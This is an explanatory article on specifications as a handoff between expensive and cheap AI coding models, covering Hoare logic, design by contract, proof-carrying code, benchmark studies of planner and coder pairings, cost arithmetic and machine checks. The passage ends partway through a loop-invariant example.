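# Specifications as an interface between cheap and expensive AI models: what they can and cannot guarantee

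## What a specification is and where models use one

A specification is a written statement of the requirements a piece of work must meet. In software, it can be precise enough for a program to test other programs against it. Developers now also use specifications to pass work between AI models. A model that is expensive to run writes the specification, and a cheaper one does the work.

For example, someone might want a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. An expensive model writes two requirements: the function must return a list in ascending order, and that list must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A cheap model reads the requirements and writes the function. A program then runs the function or analyses its code, and reports whether it meets both requirements.

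Here the expensive model is the author, the cheap model is the implementer, and the program is the checker. The person who asked for the function only supplies the requirement, which is what they want, usually stated incompletely and in ordinary language.

Four conditions have to hold for someone who asks for a sorted list to get one. The specification has to match the requirement, the implementer has to turn the specification into code, the code has to meet the specification, and code that passes the check has to behave the same way in the real world. A machine can conclusively settle only whether the code meets the specification, and only if the specification is formal, meaning that it is written in a language with exactly defined meaning.

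No mechanical test can settle whether a specification matches the requirement, because the requirement is in someone's head. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the request "remove duplicates" as an example. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. A specification can state either reading exactly, but only the user can say which is right. The sorting job has the same gap, because the person may have wanted the largest number first.

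A machine cannot tell whether the cheap model understood the specification, but a good check makes that unnecessary. If a misreading breaks something that the specification covers, the checker finds it. Without a check, the error carries over into later work. An essay from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes this happening among AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) that pass work to one another. One agent gets a requirement slightly wrong, the next treats the output as fact, and by the time a person looks, several layers of competent-looking work cover the mistake. The essay recommends handoff formats that a machine can validate. Such a format catches a missing field, but not a wrong value of the right type.

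Hoare pointed out in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) that a proof about a program holds in practice only if the programming language, as implemented on the actual machine, behaves as the proof assumes. Engineers can also prove properties of the compiler and circuits, and Hoare argued that confidence is then limited only by the reliability of the electronics.

### The forms a specification takes

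Specifications range from loose to exact. The table lists the forms roughly in that order, with one line of each for the sorting job. The order is only rough because a state machine can define the sequence of steps exactly but leave the values entirely open.

| Form | One line for the sorting job | What a machine can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured plan | "Return an empty list unchanged; merge-sort anything longer." | Little directly; a person or a model judges the result |
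| Data schema or type | `sort: list of integers → list of integers` | Reject code that returns text or a single number |
| Test | `sort([3, 1, 2]) = [1, 2, 3]` | Run the code on that one input |
| Contract | Before: every item is an integer. After: the result is ascending and has the same items. | Test both conditions at each call, or try to prove them for all inputs |
| State machine | `waiting → sorting → done`; callers read the result only in `done` | Reject a step out of order |
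| Theorem statement | For every list `xs`, `sort(xs)` is ascending and is a rearrangement of `xs`. | Check a proof, step by step |

Unlike the other entries in the table, the plan describes how to do the task. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) separates a functional specification, which covers what to build, from a technical plan, which covers how to build it and includes instructions such as which database to use. The plan in the table names merge sort, although the task didn't ask for a particular method. A cheap model could follow the plan and still make an error in the merging, or use another method and sort correctly. Plans are still commonly used, and *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) lists several systems that pass a plan from one stage to the next, including COPE, which uses plans to divide work between large and small models and so save computation.

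An informal prose specification can be enough when the implementer is capable. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a model write a 926-word specification of a coding agent, covering its command-line arguments, its error handling and its cycle of calling tools and reading the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, built an agent from it, and that agent then built a second agent from the same text. Monperrus counts both as satisfying the specification, a judgement that somebody has to make when the specification is written in prose.

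Cheaper models seem to need more structure. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) compared prose, OpenAPI (a standard format for listing a service's addresses and data) and TypeScript type declarations as ways of describing a web service to coding models. Prose was enough for the most capable models, and the structured formats used more tokens for little gain in quality. Gemini Flash, the small model in the comparison, covered all the service's routes only when it had the TypeScript declarations. GPT-5 counted as a frontier model in that comparison, so the set of models that need structure has probably changed since.

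Types can also be much more specific than "list of integers". *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how much of a developer's intent each form of specification captures, describes types that include a logical condition, such as an integer that must be greater than zero. It also describes types that depend on values, so that a matrix multiplication will not compile unless the number of columns in the first matrix equals the number of rows in the second.

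The same essay uses sorting to show the step from single tests to general properties. It starts with two example lists and their sorted versions, then replaces them with the property that each item in the result is no larger than the next. A testing tool checks this property on thousands of random lists. The property covers far more inputs than the examples did, but it leaves out half of the requirement, because a function that always returns an empty list passes. The second of the expensive model's two lines rules that function out by requiring the result to contain the same numbers as the input.

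The same sentence can appear in a contract and in a theorem statement, but it is used differently in each. Lahiri distinguishes conditions that a program evaluates while it runs from logical contracts, which a verifier examines before the program runs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification on every permitted input. Lahiri places specialised languages beyond both, with specifications so complete that a tool generates correct code from them. That leaves no work for a cheap model, because the tool writes the implementation.

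A state machine suits work where order matters more than values. *Production-Grade AI Coding System for Client-Side Development* (2026) uses one for planning. Each step has stated inputs, outputs and a completion condition. The system finishes each step and saves the results before starting the next, so later steps never work from a half-finished plan.

Real projects mix the forms. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, the specification moves from natural language towards Z, a formal notation based on set theory, while keeping as much of the ordinary wording as possible. Part of the reason is that models have trouble attending to everything in a long specification when they generate code from it, and Z's schemas divide the text into interfaces that a model can handle one at a time.

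### The Hoare triple

The standard way to write a contract exactly is the Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

P is the precondition, C is a piece of program and Q is the postcondition. In words: if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. In symbols, write s for the state of the computer's memory before the run and s′ for the state after it:

for all s and s′: if P(s), and C can take s to s′, then Q(s′).

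For the sorting job the triple is

{xs = X, and every item of X is an integer} ys := sort(xs) {ys is ascending, and ys is a rearrangement of X}.

The specification needs X to record what the list was at the start. If the postcondition compared ys with xs instead, a program that emptied xs and returned an empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of itself.

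Because of the words "and C finishes", a triple can be true even if the program never stops. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with quotient q and remainder r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is less than y, and there is no precondition beyond the variables being non-negative integers. If y is zero, each subtraction leaves the remainder unchanged and the loop never ends, but the triple is still true because it applies only to runs that finish. Hoare noted that these rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. Computer scientists now call this guarantee partial correctness, and call it total correctness when a proof also shows that the program stops.

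One of Hoare's rules applies to dividing work among models. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} both hold, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} holds, where the semicolon means "then". An author that writes down the intermediate condition R can have one cheap model write C₁ and another write C₂. Neither model needs to see the other's code, and checking each part separately is enough to check the whole.

*CLEAR* (2026), a system for machine-learning research code, divides work similarly but without the logic. Its expensive planning model splits a structured specification into bounded subtasks with stated file paths and interfaces, and cheaper models write the code, in parallel where the subtasks are independent. The planning model then integrates the pieces, because no rule of inference guarantees that they fit.

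### What the price gap buys

Companies charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so Fable costs 80 times as much. For longer prompts, Haiku costs $0.50 and $2.50, and Fable costs 16 times as much. OpenAI's prices are much the same. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI lists its cheap GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 for short prompts.

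Suppose the specification takes 1,000 tokens to write and the implementation takes 30,000, including the model's reasoning and failed attempts. Counting only output tokens, the implementation would cost $1.20 with Fable 5.2. If Fable writes only the specification, for 4 cents, and Haiku writes the implementation, for 1.5 cents, the total is 5.5 cents, about 1/22 as much. A checker that is an ordinary program adds little to that cost, and each attempt it rejects costs only another run of Haiku.

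The list prices overstate the gap somewhat, because a cheap model may use more tokens on the same job. Willison asks each new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 88.71 cents at the highest effort setting. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) reports a cost of 3.38 cents for Haiku's, which makes the ratio about 26 to 1. This compares only one drawing from each model, and the models come from different companies, but it shows that the price ratio for a job can differ from the 80 to 1 ratio per token.

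A long specification can cancel the saving. If the author needed 30,000 tokens in the example above, the specification alone would cost as much as having Fable write the code. Sorting is a favourable case, because two lines can specify a function that may take dozens. *The Specification Spectrum* warns that for a messy real application, a complete formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application. The O'Reilly essay puts the lowest total cost of most agent work somewhere between a bare prompt and full formality, with more specification for predictable jobs such as data transformation and less for exploratory ones. It gives no measurements for this, but the arithmetic also suggests it.

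Model companies now describe this division of labour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, from October 2025, describes the larger Sonnet 4.5 breaking a problem into a plan and directing several Haikus in parallel. Haiku then cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times its current price for short prompts. Anthropic now recommends Haiku 5.5 for subagent tasks, among other uses, and reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

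### Older roots

The idea that two parties can rely on a written condition instead of inspecting each other's work is much older than language models. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces reasoning about programs to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Hoare in 1969. Hoare credited Floyd with the essence of the method, which Floyd had applied to flowcharts. Hoare also concluded that a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion. This fits the use of specifications between models well, because it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the replacement.

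In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer built the idea into a programming language, Eiffel, and called it design by contract. Each routine states a precondition, which its callers must ensure, and a postcondition, which the routine must then deliver. Eiffel can test both while the program runs. A failed precondition is the caller's fault, and a failed postcondition is the routine's fault if the precondition held. A developer can apply the same rule between models to decide whose work to send back, provided that the contract itself is right.

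Meyer's programmers mostly worked for the same employer and had no reason to deceive one another. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) deals with code from strangers. An operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants to run code inside the kernel attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the code. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code. The proof may be hard to produce, but it is quick to check. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy. According to the patent *Safe to execute verification of software*, the receiver need not know who produced the code or how.

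Someone who accepts a sorting function from a cheap model is in almost the same position. But the kernel's designers write their policy once, carefully, and apply it to every program, whereas in the sorting job another model has just written a new specification. The receiver can ignore where the function came from but still has to consider who wrote the specification.

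## Handing work from an expensive model to a cheap one

Most handoffs between models today consist of prose or structured text, not formal specifications. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a study of cost and accuracy in teams of agents, gives a typical example. For five kinds of task, it uses the same instruction to tell the planning model to write a plan so complete that the executor "needs ZERO judgment calls". The planner has to number the steps and make every choice itself. If information is missing, it has to add a step to look it up, so that the executor doesn't ask the user.

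A plan like this guides the cheap model but doesn't guarantee anything about the result. It also passes on the planner's mistakes, since an executor that makes no judgement calls won't correct them. Several research groups have measured how well such handoffs work, and their results depend heavily on which models they paired and what they compared the pair with.

### From a research paper to working code

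*CLEAR* has a more elaborate handoff. A user gives it a machine-learning paper, and it produces a code repository that should reproduce the paper's experiments. A paper makes a poor specification, because it spreads the details over text, equations, tables and pseudocode, and leaves some of them out. The system works in four steps:

1. It extracts the text, formulas, tables, figures and algorithms from the paper, and keeps a record of where each piece came from. The expensive planning model turns these pieces into a structured specification, which lists algorithms, inputs and outputs, parameters, dependencies, interfaces and evaluation metrics. It also writes a short summary, which the user can correct before any coding starts.
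2. The planning model divides the work into subtasks that cheap coding models can do without going back to the paper. Jobs with more independent subtasks get more coding models.
3. The planning model compares the finished pieces with the specification, resolves conflicts and assembles the repository.
4. The system runs the repository. When something fails, it works out which subtask is responsible and sends the error, with that subtask's part of the specification, to a coding model. The coding model changes only the affected files. This repeats until the code runs and produces something to evaluate, or until the system reaches a preset limit.

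The last step can take a long time. On four tasks from MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, the system ran 35 to 49 rounds of repair per task. About half of the rounds improved on the best score so far.

The main test used PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 machine-learning papers. GPT-5.4 graded each repository against a detailed list of criteria. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the planner and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the coder, CLEAR scored 29.87 out of 100 at an average cost of $7.91 per paper. When the researchers removed the first step's parsing procedure and let Opus interpret the papers directly, the score fell to 24.14 and the cost rose to $10.08. Token use rose from 564,000 to 842,000 per paper, which the researchers attributed to models repeatedly interpreting the same material. On MLE-Bench Lite, CLEAR won medals in 14 competitions, down from 17.

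This is good evidence that a structured specification can pay for itself. The researchers switched off human review in every test, so the gain came from specifications that nobody had corrected. But the experiment doesn't show that dividing the work between two models helps, because no run used Opus in both roles. The closest run used another model, GLM-5, as both planner and coder. It scored 26.41 at $11.95, but it changed the model as well as the division of labour.

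The comparisons with rival systems have a similar problem. The paper reports that CLEAR costs 35% less than AiScientist, which scored 33.73 at $12.20 per paper. But in that comparison AiScientist ran on GLM-5, while CLEAR ran on Opus and Sonnet. When both systems used GLM-5, AiScientist scored 7 points more than CLEAR and cost 25 cents more per paper. CLEAR's price advantage seems to come at least partly from its choice of models.

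### What a plan adds

*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* varies the planner and the coder separately, which is necessary to measure how much an expensive model's plan helps a cheap one. The planner reads a programming problem and writes a short numbered plan that covers the required behaviour, edge cases, data structures and order of operations. The plan may not include code, pseudocode or alternative solutions. The coder then gets the problem and the plan, and has one try at writing the program.

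Each planner wrote three plans per problem. The researchers gave every coder the same three plans and averaged the results. They used 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, which ask for complete programs, and 217 from Code2Bench, which ask for single functions. They checked each program's correctness with the benchmarks' own tests, without using the plans.

The first experiment mostly paired models of similar size. In 27 of 44 pairs, the coder did at least as well with the other model's plan as with its own. The researchers conclude that the planner and the coder needn't be the same model, and the results support that. They don't show that the plans were useful, because coders often did worse with their own plans than with no plan. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, solved 65.14% of the LiveCodeBench problems without a plan and 56.57% with its own. Coders did at least as well with the other model's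 plan as with no plan in only 17 of the 44 pairs.

Plans from a much more capable model had a different effect. The table shows the percentage of problems that five coders solved without a plan and with one from GPT-5.6-Sol, the most capable planner in the study. The number before the B in a model's name is how many billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, make up the model.

| Coder | LiveCodeBench, no plan | LiveCodeBench, with plan | Code2Bench, no plan | Code2Bench, with plan |
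|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57 | 50.10 | 24.88 | 34.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.43 | 53.52 | 29.49 | 37.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.29 | 71.05 | 34.56 | 38.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14 | 72.95 | 36.41 | 40.25 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71 | 66.86 | 36.87 | 41.17 |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6-Sol appear to have done about equally well when both followed GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.05% of the LiveCodeBench problems and GPT-5.6-Sol solved 66.86%, a difference of about seven problems out of 175, but GPT-5.6-Sol scored higher on Code2Bench. The plans added nearly 13 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score on LiveCodeBench, but only about 1 point to GPT-5.6-Sol's.

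The two Qwen3 models in the table each gained about 26 points on LiveCodeBench, roughly doubling their scores. Qwen3-4B scored 37.71% with plans from a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, while Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large as Qwen3-4B, scored 27.43% without a plan. But Qwen3.5-27B scored 46.86% by itself, so someone already running it would lose about 9 points by handing its plans to the 4B model, and would have to save enough on the coding to make up for that.

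A plan from a less capable model can also make the coder perform worse. Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 58.29% to 50.86% with plans from Qwen3.5-27B, and to 55.24% with plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both planners score lower than Qwen3.8-27B when they work alone. One explanation is that the coder follows the plan even where its own approach would have been better.

However, a model can be good at planning but bad at coding, or the reverse. In one LiveCodeBench problem, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B both failed alone. Qwen3-8B then wrote a plan that avoided listing every subsequence of an array by sorting the array and counting how often each element would be the smallest or largest. Qwen3-8B failed to turn this plan into correct code, but Ministral-3-8B succeeded. No other combination of the two models solved the problem.

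Where possible, the researchers turned off "thinking", the mode in which a model reasons at length before answering. A plan therefore supplied some of the reasoning that a coder would normally do itself, and would probably help less with thinking on. They also didn't allow repairs after a failed test, although most practical systems do.

### When planning first makes things worse

*Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model specialised for code, scored lower when it worked from a plan written by Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model. On the 164 short functions in the HumanEval+ benchmark, the coder solved 78.0% alone and 75.6% when given the planner's analysis. The planner solved 84.1% alone.

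Miller then reversed the order. The coder wrote a solution first, Qwen3-32B reviewed it against the problem statement, and the coder fixed the reported bugs. This raised the score to 87.8%, 9.8 points above the coder alone and also above the planner alone. The score reached 90.2% when the system could also run the examples in the problem statement and retry up to three times.

Miller also went through the 15 problems that the coder solved alone but failed with a plan:

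- In seven, the planner suggested a library function, such as Python's `Counter`, and the coder used it without importing it.
- In five, the planner's approach was right, but the coder introduced a bug while carrying it out.
- In two, the planner added complexity to deal with edge cases that didn't exist.
- In one, the problem misspelled a parameter name as `delimeter` on purpose. The planner corrected it to `delimiter`, and the function no longer had the required signature.

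With the plans, the coder also solved 14 problems that it had failed alone. The net loss of one problem matches the drop from 81.1% to 80.5% on the benchmark's original tests, but not the 2.4-point drop on the extended tests, which is about four problems. Either way, the harm was small, and an ordinary program could have repaired some of it by adding the missing imports.

The comparison between planning and review may also be slightly unfair, because Miller describes giving the coder a list of allowed imports as part of the review method but doesn't mention one for planning. But the seven import failures, out of 164 problems, account for only about 4 percentage points, and review finished 12 points ahead, so most of its advantage must come from something else. Miller suggests that a report of a specific bug is easier to act on than general advice about an algorithm, which seems plausible.

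The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Qwen3-32B was only 6 points ahead of the coder it advised, so Miller's pair resembles the evenly matched pairs in the planning-coding study, where plans usually failed to help. A difference in ability can't explain everything, though, because GPT-5.6-Sol was only 7 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B on LiveCodeBench and its plans still added 13 points.

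Problem difficulty probably matters too. Miller's coder could already solve most of HumanEval+, so a plan had more chances to break a correct solution than to fix a failed one. Solving LiveCodeBench problems often depends on finding the right algorithm, which a plan can supply. Neither study compares planning with review when an expensive model is paired with a much less capable cheap one, the comparison a developer would most want to see.

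Another possible factor is whether the planner can see existing code and how it behaves. In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrite CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The planner could read reports from a debugger, a code analyser and a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time. Planning raised the rate of successful programs when it was based on these reports and lowered it when it was not. All four models did worse when the researchers shuffled the reports so that planners got ones for the wrong programs. Planning from reports about existing code is quite similar to Miller's review.

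Chong and colleagues also gave plans from two more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, to two less capable ones, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-30B. The less capable models did better with these plans than with their own, especially when the plan came from a model in the same family, but they generally still did worse than the models that wrote the plans. DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes did better than those models, mainly because it followed the plans more cautiously and broke fewer programs. Every plan started from a saved version of the code, so these tests show the effect of a single plan but not how the effects add up over a long run.

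Review also worked better when the reviewer had more to compare the code with. HumanEval+ problems come with type declarations, detailed descriptions and examples. On MBPP+, where a problem is usually one line of description and a single test, Miller found that review added only 2.3 points. Miller then had Qwen3-32B write extra examples, types and edge cases before reviewing, but this made no difference on MBPP+. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, but the result makes sense, because a model that fills in details missing from the requirement is guessing.

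### When the handoff saves money

A pair of models can match an expensive model and still cost more, because the expensive model has to write the specification and the cheap one may fail several times. Suppose the specification costs s, each attempt costs c, each check costs k, and an attempt passes the check with probability p. If the attempts are independent of one another, it takes 1/p of them on average to get a pass, so

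expected cost = s + (c + k)/p.

In this invented example, the specification costs $1, each attempt by the cheap model costs $0.20 and each check costs $0.05. The alternative is an expensive model that works without a written specification, costs $3 per attempt and passes the same check 80% of the time.

| Who does the work | Pass rate | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 0.25 | 1 + 0.25/0.25 | $2.00 |
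| Expensive model | 0.80 | 3.05/0.80 | $3.81 |
| Cheap model | 0.05 | 1 + 0.25/0.05 | $6.00 |

The cheap model saves money even though it fails three times out of four. With these figures, it remains the better choice as long as it passes more than about 9% of the time. If the check requires the written specification no matter which model does the work, the expensive route also costs the extra dollar, and the threshold falls to about 7%.

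The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chance of passing. In practice, a model may pass easily on some tasks and never on others. An average pass rate of 25% could mean that it always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest, so retrying those would waste money. A developer can limit the waste by stopping after a fixed number of attempts and calling the expensive model. With a limit of four attempts, a task that the cheap model can never do costs $1.00 for the specification, $1.00 for the failed attempts and $3.81 for the expensive model, or $5.81 in total. But for a cheap model with a steady 25% pass rate, the limit raises the expected cost from $2.00 to $2.89, because the model fails four times in a row about 32% of the time and the developer then has to pay for the expensive one.

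*Who Plans, Who Edits?* (Dai and Mohammadi, 2026) reports a case of this problem in a system that repairs analogue chip layouts. The system's controller chose a sequence of models to try, using a version of the same formula in which cost and pass rate can differ between attempts. For one broken connection, the predicted success rate after three attempts was above 99.9%, but the repair failed in one of two trials. The reports from the design tools didn't show which wire had to be connected, so every model that tried lacked the same information.

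Their results also show how much the choice of comparison matters. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the study, completed 1 of 11 repairs alone and 16 of 17 when the expensive GPT-6 Astra told it what to change. When Luna planned and Astra edited instead, the pair completed only 3 of 11. On a digital-to-analogue converter, Astra and Luna together cost $0.58 per successful repair, about half the $1.19 that Astra cost alone. But GPT-6 Sol, priced between the two, did the job alone for $0.28.

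On an amplifier, the pair cost $0.43, Astra alone cost $0.27, and Sol cost $0.11. The amplifier had two faults that affected each other, so it helped to give one model everything and have it fix both at once. On four new tasks, however, Sol completed six of eight repairs and failed both attempts at the broken connection, while Astra completed seven. The number of runs is small, but the results suggest trying a mid-priced model on the whole task before considering a handoff.

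In a typical run, 81% of the spending on models went on input, mainly the tools' reports and the description of the layout. The example in the previous section counted only output tokens, so it understates the cost of a handoff when both models have to read a lot of material.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) found an even less favourable result for ordinary programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 either wrote the code itself or specified the work for a small model, inspected the code it returned and applied it. Hidden tests checked the result. In the first study, Opus working alone passed all 15 trials at $0.136 per success. One way of delegating to a version of Qwen3-Coder passed 12 of 15 at $0.214 per success, and another passed 14 of 15 at $0.199. These figures count only the spending on Opus, so they treat the small model's work as free.

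In a second study, Opus alone passed all 45 trials at a cost of $0.153 per success. Delegating to Nemotron Cascade 2, another small model, passed 12 of 45 at $1.313 per success. These totals include 16 trials that Jain reran because a spending limit had stopped them before they began. Counting those 16 as failures lowers the totals to 37 for Opus alone and 8 for delegation.

A better small model wouldn't have fixed this by itself, because delegation in the second study would have lost money even if every attempt had passed. Each delegated trial cost an average of $0.35 in Opus tokens, more than twice the cost of having Opus do the job. The tasks were so small that specifying and inspecting the work cost more than doing it. In the formula, k is large when an expensive model inspects every attempt, and the system pays k again after each failure. If an ordinary program does the inspecting instead,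 k stays close to zero.

The check can also lower the pass rate by rejecting code that works. Jain's second study required the small models to leave the parameter lists of existing functions unchanged. Some parameters had names such as `_entries`, where the underscore marks a value that the code doesn't use yet. The small models often removed the underscore once they had used the value, and the system rejected the code. Jain later ran the hidden tests on 36 pieces of code that the system had rejected only for this reason, and 19 passed.

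O'Reilly's essay on agent specifications argues for spending more on s by reviewing the specification before implementation starts. It recommends asking one agent for the smallest specification that another agent could implement safely, then having a different agent look for contradictions, missing failure cases and ways to pass the written criteria while violating the intent. A person makes the final judgement. The essay doesn't estimate the savings. But an error in the specification affects every attempt, and the formula can't reveal it because p counts all results that pass the check, including wrong ones.

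In Dai and Mohammadi's system, a bad plan can waste money but can't get a faulty layout past the contract's checks. The planner's instructions specify what to change and why, but the system never uses them to decide whether a repair is finished. The engineers set the acceptance conditions in advance, such as a limit on how much bandwidth the amplifier may lose, and the chip-design tools recheck them after every edit. None of the accepted layouts violated those conditions.

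## How a machine checks work against a specification

A tool can check an amplifier's bandwidth by measuring it and comparing the result with a limit. But a software specification usually covers every input the program might receive, and a function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Some checks run the program on a few of these inputs, while others analyse its code to draw conclusions about all of them.

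The table lists the main kinds of check, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | A schema and a piece of data | Pass, or the fields that break the schema | The form of that piece of data | Milliseconds |
| Type checking | Code with type declarations | Pass, or the lines with errors | All inputs, but only the kinds of value | Seconds |
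| Example tests | Code, inputs and expected outputs | Pass or fail for each example | The listed inputs | Seconds, plus writing the examples |
| Property-based tests | Code, a property and a description of valid inputs | Pass, or an input that breaks the property | A random sample of inputs | Seconds to minutes |
| Runtime monitor | A running program and a property | An alarm if the program breaks the property | Whatever happens in use | Extra work on every run |
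| Model checking | A model of a system and a property | Proved, or a series of steps that breaks the property | Every state the model can reach | Seconds to days |
| Deductive verification | Code, a contract and hints for the proof | Proved, a counterexample or unknown | Every permitted input | Seconds to minutes, plus finding the hints |
| Proof assistant | A theorem and a complete proof | Accepted or rejected | Everything the theorem covers | Usually seconds to minutes, plus finding the proof |

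A check that covers more inputs isn't always harder to pass. A type checker covers every input, but it accepts a sorting function that returns its list unchanged. The single test `sort([3, 1, 2]) = [1, 2, 3]` rejects that function.

### From schemas to model checkers

A schema validator compares data with a description of its form, such as a rule that the field `sorted` must hold a list of integers. Developers can also enforce a schema while a model is writing. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model sets this probability to zero for any token that would break the schema. The output then always fits the schema, unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing. However, the schema in this example also allows `{"sorted": [3, 1, 2]}`, where the integers are out of order.

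A type checker works out what kind of value each expression produces, without running the code. In languages such as Rust, the compiler does this whenever it builds the program, so the check takes almost no extra computation.

Example tests do run the code, but somebody has to choose the inputs. A developer who doesn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either, as Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. Having one model write the tests and another write the code should help, as long as the two models don't overlook the same cases.

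Property-based tests, like the earlier one that tried random lists, leave the choice of inputs to a tool. The value of a pass depends on how often those inputs trigger the bug. If a bug affects a fraction f of the generated inputs, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If a bug affects one input in a thousand, 100 tests miss it about 90% of the time, and 10,000 tests miss it less than 0.01% of the time. Both will almost certainly miss a bug that appears only for one particular 64-bit number. Property-based testing is in regular use. In April 2026, the developers of Hypothesis, a Python tool for writing property-based tests, released a collection of 28,928 of these tests from 1,529 code repositories.

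Models can also write the properties. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1, that reads a Python package, infers properties from its documentation and code, and tests them with Hypothesis. The work involved researchers at Anthropic. On 100 popular packages, the agent produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of these and judged 56% valid, so each valid bug cost about $10. They drew the 50 from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest, so the valid share of all 984 may be lower. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later scale, 18 were valid.

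One valid report concerned a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. The numbers should always be positive, but some were negative. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers had to trace the error to an unstable calculation themselves. The test was still useful, because stating that a number must be positive takes much less knowledge than writing a formula that keeps it positive.

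Another report turned out to be a false alarm. The agent had guessed a property to test, that the `easter()` function in the dateutil package always returns a Sunday, and the function returned other days for some years. The package's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use different calendars. A failed test shows that the code and the property disagree, but not which one is wrong.

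A runtime monitor evaluates a property while the program does real work, as Eiffel does with its contracts. It covers exactly the inputs that occur in practice, but it can't find an error before it happens. Once an error occurs, the monitor can only raise an alarm or stop the program before the wrong result spreads.

A model checker works before the program runs, on a simplified description of a system's states and the steps between them. In the sorting job's state machine, for example, callers may read the result only in the state `done`. If several callers and the sorting function run at once, ordinary tests may never hit the order in which a caller reads too early. A model checker tries every order and returns the steps that lead to the error. This becomes difficult as the number of states grows, since just 30 on/off switches have more than a billion combinations. Developers therefore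 often leave details out of the model, and the result applies to the real program only as far as the model matches it.

### A proof in full

Deductive verification checks the code itself for every permitted input. A verifier turns the code and its contract into a logical formula, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code meets the contract.

Take a function that returns the larger of two integers, x and y:

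`if x ≥ y then r := x else r := y`

It has no precondition, and its postcondition, Q, is

r ≥ x and r ≥ y.

(For non-negative inputs, a function that returned x + y would also satisfy Q.)

The verifier works backwards from Q. The weakest precondition of a piece of code C, written wp(C, Q), is the least demanding condition that guarantees that C finishes with Q true. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in 1975. This function needs two of his rules, one for assignments and one for choices:

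wp(r := E, Q) = Q with E in place of r

wp(if B then C₁ else C₂, Q) = (if B, then wp(C₁, Q)) and (if not B, then wp(C₂, Q))

The assignment rule works because r has the value E after the assignment, so Q is true of r afterwards exactly when it was true of E before. Applying it to the two branches gives

wp(r := x, Q) = x ≥ x and x ≥ y

wp(r := y, Q) = y ≥ x and y ≥ y.

The rule for choices combines them:

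(if x ≥ y, then x ≥ x and x ≥ y) and (if x < y, then y ≥ x and y ≥ y).

This has to be true for all x and y because the function accepts any two integers. In the first half, x ≥ x is always true, and x ≥ y is assumed. In the second half, y ≥ x follows from the assumption that x < y, and y ≥ y is always true. This proves the function correct for every pair of integers without running it.

Loops are harder, because the verifier doesn't know how many times a loop will run. It needs an invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Hoare's division program starts with q = 0 and r = x. As long as r ≥ y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. A suitable invariant is

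x = r + y × q.

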